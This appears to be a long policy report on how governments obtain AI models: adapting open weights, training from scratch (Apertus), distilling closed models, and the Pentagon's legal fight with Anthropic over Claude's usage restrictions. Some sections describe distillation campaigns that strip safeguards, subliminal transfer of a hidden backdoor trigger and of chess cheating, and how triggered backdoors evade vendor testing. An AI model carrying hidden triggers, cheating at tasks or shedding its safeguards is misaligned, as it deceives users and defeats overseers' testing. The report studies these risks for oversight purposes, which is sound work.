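Upstage, another contestant, was accused of deriving its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage's chief executive responded at a public session on 2 January by showing training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The accuser apologised. Such records are also useful for safety, because an auditor with checkpoints can find out when a bad behaviour first appeared. A country that adapts open weights has these records only for its own small share of the training.

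Otherwise the contest had little to do with safety, and an entirely home-grown model can still answer dangerous questions. The qualities The Asia Business Daily lists are performance, usefulness in the field, cost and impact.

Independence did not bring South Korea level with the leaders either. In August all three remaining teams, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, advanced to the third round. Money Today (2026) reported that the ministry was considering a major restructuring because the gap with the best foreign models was still significant. Grogan had argued in March that open models had reached the frontier and that large-scale pretraining no longer protected the companies that could afford it. South Korea's experience suggests that pretraining still protects them a fair amount, at least from newcomers who train everything themselves.

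### How much computing Apertus took

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents the Swiss model in unusual detail. The model comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. It published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the data.

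A rule of thumb gives the amount of computing that a model like this needs:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The larger Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each of 4,096 chips does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training takes about 45 days.

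The team's estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about 7% higher, since the rule leaves out some of the work. The assumed speed was more optimistic. At full scale each chip processed 723 tokens a second, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by the same rule, which stretches the job to 59 days. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think 90 days is realistic once everything is set up, because chips fail and runs have to restart. The team tried a less precise number format that ran 26% faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the model's errors jumped and they had to switch back. The main run used around 6 million chip-hours, nearly 700 times as many as the larger SEA-LION-v4.8.

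The same rule gives an estimate of 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations for training Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. That is slightly more than for Apertus, and Singapore got the benefit of this training for free.

Companies at the frontier use far more computation, although they rarely publish figures for their current models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, a model from mid-2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 75 times as many as Apertus. At the speed the Swiss team measured, its 4,096 chips would need almost 13 years to perform that many. Today's leading models are more than a year newer than Grok 4. A good scientific supercomputer is enough for a state to train a useful model from scratch, but not to reproduce a frontier model.

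The United States has more resources for this. An executive order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform and to train scientific foundation models on it. These models are meant for research in fields such as materials and nuclear energy, unlike general assistants such as ChatGPT. Several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on as partners, so the mission includes both models the government trains itself and hosted company models. The order requires the platform to meet classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity standards, which protect the data and the weights but do not specify what a chemistry model should do when a cleared user asks it for something dangerous.

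### How the Swiss team handled safety

The Apertus team assumed that anyone who downloaded the model could undo its safety training, so it began by filtering the training data. It removed personal details, abusive text, and websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from copies of the web made before they opted out. Data filtering is the most durable kind of safeguard for an open model because later training cannot easily restore what the original data left out. But these filters do not specifically target hazardous technical knowledge, which would enable the gravest misuse.

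The team also made it harder for the model to recite its training text. During pretraining, the software skipped about 2% of tokens when scoring the model's predictions, choosing them so that identical passages always had the same gaps. The model therefore never learned to fill those gaps word for word. It did not memorise the team's test passages even when they appeared 128 times in the training data. It did memorise famous texts such as Shakespeare and the Bible, because they appear online in many slightly different forms and the gaps fell in different places. A ministry that wants to train on case files should examine both this technique and its weakness, because the same claimant's details often appear in several versions of a form.

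The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter for contested political and moral questions. Its 11 articles cover matters such as preventing harm and keeping humans in control. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each article. This is encouraging, but the survey was not a very demanding test, since few people object to courtesy or accuracy in the abstract. A language model then scored possible answers against the charter from 1 to 9, and the team trained Apertus to favour the higher-scoring answers.

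Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did this scoring. For uncontroversial topics the team used a scoring model built on Meta's Llama, and it adapted its tokenizer from Mistral's. The team did not build Apertus from any company's weights, but it used companies' models to help judge which of Apertus's answers were good. A small public team probably could not have avoided this, and an overseer should ask about it whenever a government describes a model as fully its own.

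The larger Apertus model had middling results on HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. It complied 31.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, 10.6% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 8.0% for the European EuroLLM-22B. Apertus complied with 10.3% of plainly worded requests and 36.2% of requests that used tricks people had devised to get round refusals. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they did not pursue resistance to such tricks, because whoever deploys the model has to provide that protection with outside filters.

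The other gap is language coverage. The team fine-tuned Apertus in 149 languages, but the multilingual safety test it used covers only 12. On that test, the larger model did about as well in Thai and Serbian as in English, which is encouraging but limited evidence about the untested languages. Team members also manually tested whether the model would help with weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in small languages. They found things to improve but nothing that justified a delay, and they set up a public channel for reporting bad answers. They advise deploying Apertus only after further testing for the particular use.

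The Swiss have kept developing Apertus, which matters because an abandoned model gets no fixes. Version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, added image input, reasoning and a longer context window, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads and real uses, but also continuing weakness on key tasks. The first version's safety results do not carry over to version 1.5, because images give users new ways to get a harmful request past the model.

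### What each route does to the four layers

| Layer | Adapting an open-weight model | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| In-model safeguards | They arrive with the base model, and further training may weaken them | The builder creates them, perhaps with company models as judges |
| Surrounding safeguards | None arrive; the builder can download a filter such as SEA-Guard or make one | The same |
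| Usage policy | The base model's licence applies, but nobody watches for breaches | The builder writes its own |
| Safety practices | The builder needs its own, and has records only of its own training | The builder needs its own, but can keep complete records |

The usage policy is the easiest layer to overlook on the second route. The Swiss charter for Apertus covers how the model should answer people but not what a government may do with it, and no vendor's contract sets those limits.

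For the invented labour ministry with two official languages, adapting an open model would almost certainly be the better choice. It would solve the language problem with a few thousand chip-hours, and the money saved could pay for testers who speak the smaller language. But the ministry should budget for repeating the work. SEA-LION has moved from Llama to Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron as better models appeared. Each new base model has different refusals and faults, and sometimes a different licence, so the ministry would have to repeat its safety tests with each upgrade. Under the EU's AI Act, a large enough modification can also make the modifier legally responsible as a provider.

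## Copying a model from its answers

The strongest models are mostly closed, so only the developer and its partners hold the weights. But anyone with an account can distil these models by asking them questions and training another model on the answers.

Public bodies already distil openly on a modest scale, as AI Singapore did with answers from Google's and Alibaba's models. American officials complain about much larger campaigns involving Chinese companies, but they do not accuse the Chinese state of doing the copying itself.

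### How distillation works

The builder starts with a pretrained student model and gathers questions about the skill it wants, such as finding bugs in code. It sends these to the teacher and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out, because the student learns more from a worked solution than from a bare result. It discards bad answers, such as code that fails to run, and fine-tunes the student on the rest, so that the student learns to predict, piece by piece, what the teacher would write.

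Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today* that a typical set has about a million questions and that good questions are often harder to get than good answers.

The original method, from 2015, gave the student more to learn from. For the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might put 90% on Canberra and 6% on Sydney, and the student learned to match all these probabilities. A company's paying customers generally see only the finished text. Lambert therefore prefers the term "synthetic data" for what people now call distillation, as he explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

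A teacher can also grade the student's answers, as Alibaba's Qwen did for the Swiss model Apertus. Neither use is improper in itself, and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

### Why skills transfer better than safeguards

The teacher's good answers all demonstrate its skills, but they include a refusal only where someone asked for something it declines. Suppose a ministry collects a million answers about benefit law and spreadsheets, and one question in 10,000 triggers a refusal. A quality filter that removes unhelpful answers will probably delete all 100 refusals, so the student trains on nearly a million examples of doing what the user asked and none of declining. This could even make the student less likely to refuse requests it used to decline.

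A builder who wants a copied model to have restrictions can deliberately collect examples to train them in. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek asking Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. The same technique would work for requests about weapons. A government that distils a model with the vendor's permission could ask the vendor for a large set of refusals, including refusals of disguised requests, and train on them alongside the ordinary answers.

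The safeguards surrounding a model are never copied to the student, but they can limit what it learns. For instance, if a copier's cybersecurity question triggers Fable 5's classifiers, the copier gets only the weaker model's answer. The student may therefore miss some of the most dangerous skills.

Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that dangerous capabilities could spread with many protections gone. This is a reasonable prediction, but Anthropic's report gives no test results for it. In the White House memorandum NSTM-4, which ASIS International quotes, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation lets copiers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Even without such intent, a builder who never thinks about refusals will end up without most of them. The American standards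 agency NIST found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in security.

### What American companies and agencies allege

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. The companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's skills in coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it traced the accounts with high confidence, partly by matching technical records to particular staff. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and it uses its report to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported.

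OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to lawmakers that month, according to Michigan Public (2026). Lawfare reports that Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries.

Kratsios issued NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April. In it, he described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities "principally based in China". He also conceded that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports. The copies can appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. An official who chooses a model by its benchmark scores could easily overrate a distilled copy.

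The fullest accusation came in September in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It also lists the models each company targeted.

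According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the advisory's list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek could not have used them to train R1, though it might have used them for later versions of V3.

The claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also disputed. In July, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*), and the advisory repeats the charge. Some researchers saw no evidence for it (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3 much.

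The advisory says that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but not that the government ordered, paid for or ran the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing. The state could still benefit. Anthropic warns that companies can pass distilled capabilities to the military and intelligence services, and a Chinese agency, like anyone else, can download the models that these companies publish. The agency would then have a second-hand copy, with whatever safeguards the company had decided to add.

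### China's reply and its academic critics

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the advisory unfounded accusations and smears, and said Chinese AI results from technological self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the ministry did not answer any allegations about particular companies. By 18 September, China was also warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

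Chinese academics have made a more detailed case. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), published before the advisory, mostly disputes how much the copying matters and whether "theft" is the right word for it. It points out that two well-known American academic models, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, also learned from the output of GPT models. Lambert confirms that American academics once worried about breaking the same terms of service, and says the companies never acted against small developers.

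The Fudan article also mentions that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. This is a fair charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't make fraudulent accounts more acceptable. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the article presents this as distillation in the other direction. This example is weaker because Moonshot had published the weights, so Cursor was adapting an open model, much as Singapore does.

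The article's best argument is that a student model can learn from a teacher's answers to imitate it on particular tasks, but those answers do not contain the teacher's internal design or the engineering that makes it cheap to run. DeepSeek has published original work on both, including methods that let a model handle long texts at lower cost.

### Is distillation the core of these companies' strategy?

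The three agencies say that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop AI. Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of this claim. The table shows two estimates of the total tokens in each company's exchanges, one assuming a cautious 1,000 tokens per exchange and the other 25,000, the top of the range that Lambert considers plausible when answers include long reasoning or code.

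| Company | Exchanges with Claude | At 1,000 tokens each | At 25,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 325 billion |
| Total | about 16.5 million | about 16.5 billion | about 414 billion |

Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens. The cautious total is about 0.1% of that, and the high total is under 3%, so the companies could not have built their models mainly from Claude's answers.

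But builders use distilled answers mainly in fine-tuning, which needs far less data than pretraining. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and MiniMax's share alone is between two-thirds and 16 times that size. The number of exchanges Anthropic reported is also close to the roughly 17 million questions and answers that AI Singapore used to fine-tune SEA-LION version 3. By Anthropic's figures, then, at least MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough data to improve a model's coding noticeably. Lambert expects DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect because it is so small.

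These are also only the exchanges that one developer detected. The advisory alleges copying from three other American developers and by three more companies, so the true total could be several times larger. However, its figures are loose, such as "billions of tokens" for the six companies together and also billions for Z.AI alone. The advisory infers from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core, but the published numbers are too vague to support that inference.

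Much of a leading model's skill now comes from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Training on a teacher model's answers can prepare a student model for this stage but cannot replace it. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as a result. An investor writing on Interconnected expects losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for the smaller independent companies.

Although it supports sanctions, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular company. The agencies may have classified evidence that settles the question. Their published evidence supports calling distillation a valuable shortcut to particular skills, but not the core of how these companies build models.

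### Proposed American laws

A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the government to investigate this question. The Next Web reports that members introduced it on 15 April 2026 and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. It still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign entities of concern had extracted capabilities from American models, how they did it and whether their governments materially helped. It would report to Congress 30 days later, with annual updates for three years. The government would also publish a list of attackers. Officials would have to decide whether to restrict American exports to the companies on it, and the president could freeze their property.

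NSTM-4 commits the administration to sharing information with American developers, helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them and exploring ways to hold foreign copiers accountable, but it creates no penalties. Coordination has been slow, partly because the companies are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors tell each other.

These measures could affect governments that have not copied any models. Alibaba is one of the six companies in the advisory, and some SEA-LION models build on Alibaba's Qwen. Just Security warns that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for American firms whose products use Chinese open-weight models. A public programme that depends on American cloud services or partners should probably monitor the bill for the same reason.

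For a ministry in a friendly country, the developer's contract is the more immediate obstacle. Developers' terms have long banned distillation for competing purposes. According to the Fudan article, there is no clear precedent on whether distillation also infringes intellectual property. A ministry that wants a small internal model may not count as a competitor, but it should get written permission.

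Permission also affects the quality of the copy. The advisory recommends that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. A builder without permission may therefore train on answers the developer has deliberately made worse, and may not notice until the student gives bad advice.

### Hidden traits

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns what its teacher's answers show. In some conditions, it also picks up traits that the answers do not show, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained only on these numbers then began naming owls as its favourite animal.

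This worked when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that it failed when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. According to one explanation, summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student from the same base model acquires a similar shift as it learns to reproduce those numbers. In a student from a different base model, the same changes in the numbers would have no particular connection with owls.

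Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more serious traits can pass in this way:

- They trained a teacher to count letters in text and then had it answer unrelated questions. A student trained on 11,000 of those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters.
- They gave another teacher a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. It answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that saw only its number sequences did the same on 23.5% of such prompts, and never on prompts with men's names.
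- They steered a third teacher towards cheating at computer chess. Its student, again trained on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

The chess and backdoor figures come from students that learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, and an outside copier seldom sees those probabilities. In a harder test, where the student had to predict the output of a small random network, it learned something useful from the probabilities but only the format of the answer from text alone. The letter-counting student, however, needed only text.

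Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the channel is dependable. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the rest fixed. In their experiments the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student receiving the same opening instruction in training and in use. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the matching instruction, but in 12.9% with no instruction, not far above its starting rate of 8.9%. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA for their students, so their results show what can pass under that method but not whether the same would pass under full fine-tuning.

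Good traits could in principle transfer the same way, since the explanation doesn't depend on whether a trait is harmful, and letter counting is a useful skill. But there is little evidence yet that safety does. In *Mechanist* (2026), a student trained on harmless-looking data from an unsafe teacher gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions about laboratory safety, compared with 20.3% for the untrained model and 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher. The two-point improvement with the ordinary teacher is too small to rely on, and that teacher was probably about as safe as the student was before training. A better test would use a teacher with extra safety training.

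A state that trains a Qwen or Apertus model on Claude's answers should therefore not expect any of Claude's hidden traits, good or bad, to transfer. The danger is greater when both models belong to the same family. A contractor might adapt an open model for a ministry, which then uses it to train a smaller, cheaper version from the same base. If the contractor's version contains a backdoor, the ministry could pass it on to the smaller model, and inspecting the training data may not reveal it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes such data as showing little or no trace of the trait to a human reader or another model. Training the smaller model from a different base should prevent the transfer, though the ministry would still need to test that model itself.

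*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can also pass through a judge's scores, but no transfer was detected when the judge was built on a different model. This is mildly reassuring for Apertus, because the Qwen model that judged its answers has a different origin.

### What distillation does to the four layers

Safeguards trained into a model carry over to a distilled copy only to the extent that the builder collects examples of them. The copy may also keep some refusals from its own earlier training. An overseer can learn a lot by asking how many refusals the training set contained, on which subjects and in which languages.

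The builder of a distilled model has to supply all the surrounding safeguards, as with an open-weight model. An open-weight model at least comes with a licence, whereas the teacher model's usage policy usually forbids making the copy. That policy doesn't cover how a government should use the copy, so the state has to write its own rules.

When a builder copies a model without permission, the most important thing it fails to get is the developer's safety practices. The developer's test results are for its own weights, not the copy's, and its staff will not explain them to someone they regard as a thief. If the developer later finds that its model gives dangerous medical advice in certain circumstances, it will warn its customers but has no reason to warn the builder, whose copy may have learned the same advice from the original model's answers.

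## Compelling a developer or taking it over

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so those two governments, unlike others, can use their legal powers against a developer that refuses their terms. The Pentagon threatened to do this in February 2026, when Anthropic would not give up its last two conditions on the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon already had the model, and the dispute was about who sets the rules for it.

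### From two red lines to an ultimatum

In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and strike targets without a human decision.

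Amodei gave a different reason for each ban. He said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows practices that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Claude's reliability is a technical question that its developer is well placed to judge. The surveillance argument is partly a complaint about gaps in the law, and a software company has less claim to decide how to fill them.

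Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum of 9 January 2026 turned the request into policy for every vendor. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that these threats contradict each other, since one implies that the technology is a danger and the other that it is essential to the country.

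Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

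This last order went much further than ending a contract. Amazon and Google, both Pentagon contractors, supply the computers that Anthropic runs on. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) observed in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the order would have cut the company off from the infrastructure it needs to operate.

The Pentagon finalised the designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by its technology chief, Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

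### Two statutes, two rulings

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon was relying on two statutes that define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 of Title 10, which covers national security systems, defines it as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines it as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. An American company in a contract dispute fits the second definition more easily than the first.

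The California court, which heard the case under Section 3252, blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin held that the statute targets covert acts such as hidden code, not open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who holds a different post, wrote it. The statute also requires a discussion of milder measures, but nobody had recorded one. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic.

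Lin also found that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, which violates the First Amendment. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a high security clearance and government customers praised its work. The punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. However, Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

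The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears cases under the 2018 act, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September it rejected Anthropic's challenge, two to one.

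Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk to national security. He concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of its opinions on AI regulation, and that the Pentagon gave the company prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

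The two courts therefore interpreted the same week in February in opposite ways. Lin gave most weight to what Trump and Hegseth wrote at the time, and their posts about "arrogance" and a "woke company" are hard to read as a technical assessment. Katsas gave most weight to the refused contract term, without which there would have been no dispute. Both can be partly right, because the government may have had a legitimate reason to drop Anthropic and still have punished it for its speech.

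Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted in March that the designation would not survive in court. They were right about Section 3252 but, so far, wrong about the 2018 act. After both rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the wider boycott remains unlawful.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Writing that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels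 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Is a vendor's influence a risk in itself?

The government's best argument is that a commander who depends on Claude in combat also depends on choices Anthropic made months earlier, even if Anthropic is not hostile. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of principles and values, and it admits that it builds in restrictions. Katsas noted that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The customer cannot read the weights to find out what else the training has put there. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black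 box" and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

The Pentagon also had specific reasons for concern. Michael said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive later questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that anyone tried to stop it. Still, an officer planning an operation would want to know beforehand whether a tool will be available.

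The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief for the government, makes this argument on democratic grounds. It says a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

The main reply is that the Pentagon can protect itself. Once it became clear that Anthropic could not shut down or alter an installed copy, the government argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before they approve it, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other black-box model.

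Testing is a weaker protection than this suggests. The backdoored models in the distillation experiments misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared, so a tester who never tried the trigger would find nothing wrong. The Pentagon is therefore right that a vendor could hide something in an update. But OpenAI, Google and xAI could do the same, and the Pentagon has been moving its classified work to their models. Anthropic differed in stating its limits openly, and an agency can plan around a limit it knows about. The concern is a good reason to test carefully and keep several vendors, but it doesn't provide much reason to single out one.

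The ruling could still lead cautious vendors to remove refusals from government copies, including ones the agency would have wanted, because the D.C. Circuit has now counted a vendor's built-in restrictions as support for excluding that vendor. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may also be more careful about airing disputes with the Pentagon, in which case overseers would hear less about disagreements over safety. An agency could reduce both problems by asking the vendor for a list of what the model will refuse, testing each item, and agreeing in writing which refusals to keep.

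### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on it. The act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden had already used it to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, but he relied only on Title VII, which covers gathering information. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which can compel a company to act.

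The central provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a), gives the president two powers. The priorities power lets him require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before any others. The allocations power lets him distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence. Agencies regularly use the priorities power but have barely used the allocations power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminium.

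A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c), lets companies refuse a priority order on some grounds. A company may refuse if it does not supply the item or perform the service, or if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The Commerce Department can direct otherwise in either case.

A demand for priority access would therefore have a strong legal basis. Suppose Anthropic were short of computing capacity and the Pentagon wanted its requests answered first, which would only make other customers wait longer. The service already exists, the Pentagon would accept the normal terms, and neither ground for refusal would apply.

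The law is less clear on whether the government could demand the same model without the usage policy. The government would argue that Claude's weights and abilities stay the same and only the contract changes, which is the sort of condition the allocations power seems to cover. Anthropic would argue that its restrictions are part of the product, so it doesn't offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone. It could also argue that the government was refusing its regular terms. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocations power arguably favours the government, though he quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's view that neither side has "a slam dunk".

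The California case has since produced evidence for both sides. Anthropic had given the Pentagon's suppliers a looser policy than it gave its commercial customers, which makes the policy look like a term of sale that varies with the buyer. But every version for the Pentagon included the two bans, so Anthropic can say the bans were never negotiable.

The third demand, for a Claude retrained to remove its safeguards, has the weakest legal basis. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the act does not clearly say that the government can make a company produce something it does not normally supply. Some agencies believe the government can. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress should have said so plainly if it meant to grant that power. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of agencies that find vast powers in ambiguous laws,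 and recently struck down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs on similar grounds.

The government does have an argument from the text of the Defense Production Act, whose definition of services includes developing critical technology. Because the act grants a power to compel, the government would also be in a stronger position than the FBI was in 2015 and 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps, and a magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. But forced retraining also raises a First Amendment objection. Some lawyers argue that choosing a model's values is a form of expression, a question the Supreme Court has not settled. If they are right, the government would be making Anthropic express values it rejects.

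The government's legal basis for compelling a developer gets weaker with each demand, because each is further from the company's existing business. The first demand is for the company's ordinary service, but sooner. The second is for the same service on terms the company has never offered, and the third is for a model it has never made.

| Demand | What the state receives | Effect on the safety layers |
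|---|---|---|
| Priority access | Earlier or guaranteed access to the existing model | All four stay, and the developer keeps running its share |
| The same model without the usage policy | The same access, or the same installed copy, on new terms | The usage policy goes; refusals in the weights stay, and so do any filters the copy already had |
| A retrained model | New weights, and authority over part of the training | The usage policy and the targeted refusals go; the developer's old test results no longer apply |

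A demand to remove the policy on an isolated copy could easily lead to a demand to retrain Claude. The policy is only a contract, so removing it would change what the Pentagon may do but not how Claude behaves. If Claude's training still made it refuse a task, an official who had just won the legal argument would probably ask for retraining.

Retraining would also be slow, because Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. To understand how the changes might go wrong, the Pentagon would depend on the expertise of staff who may have objected to the work.

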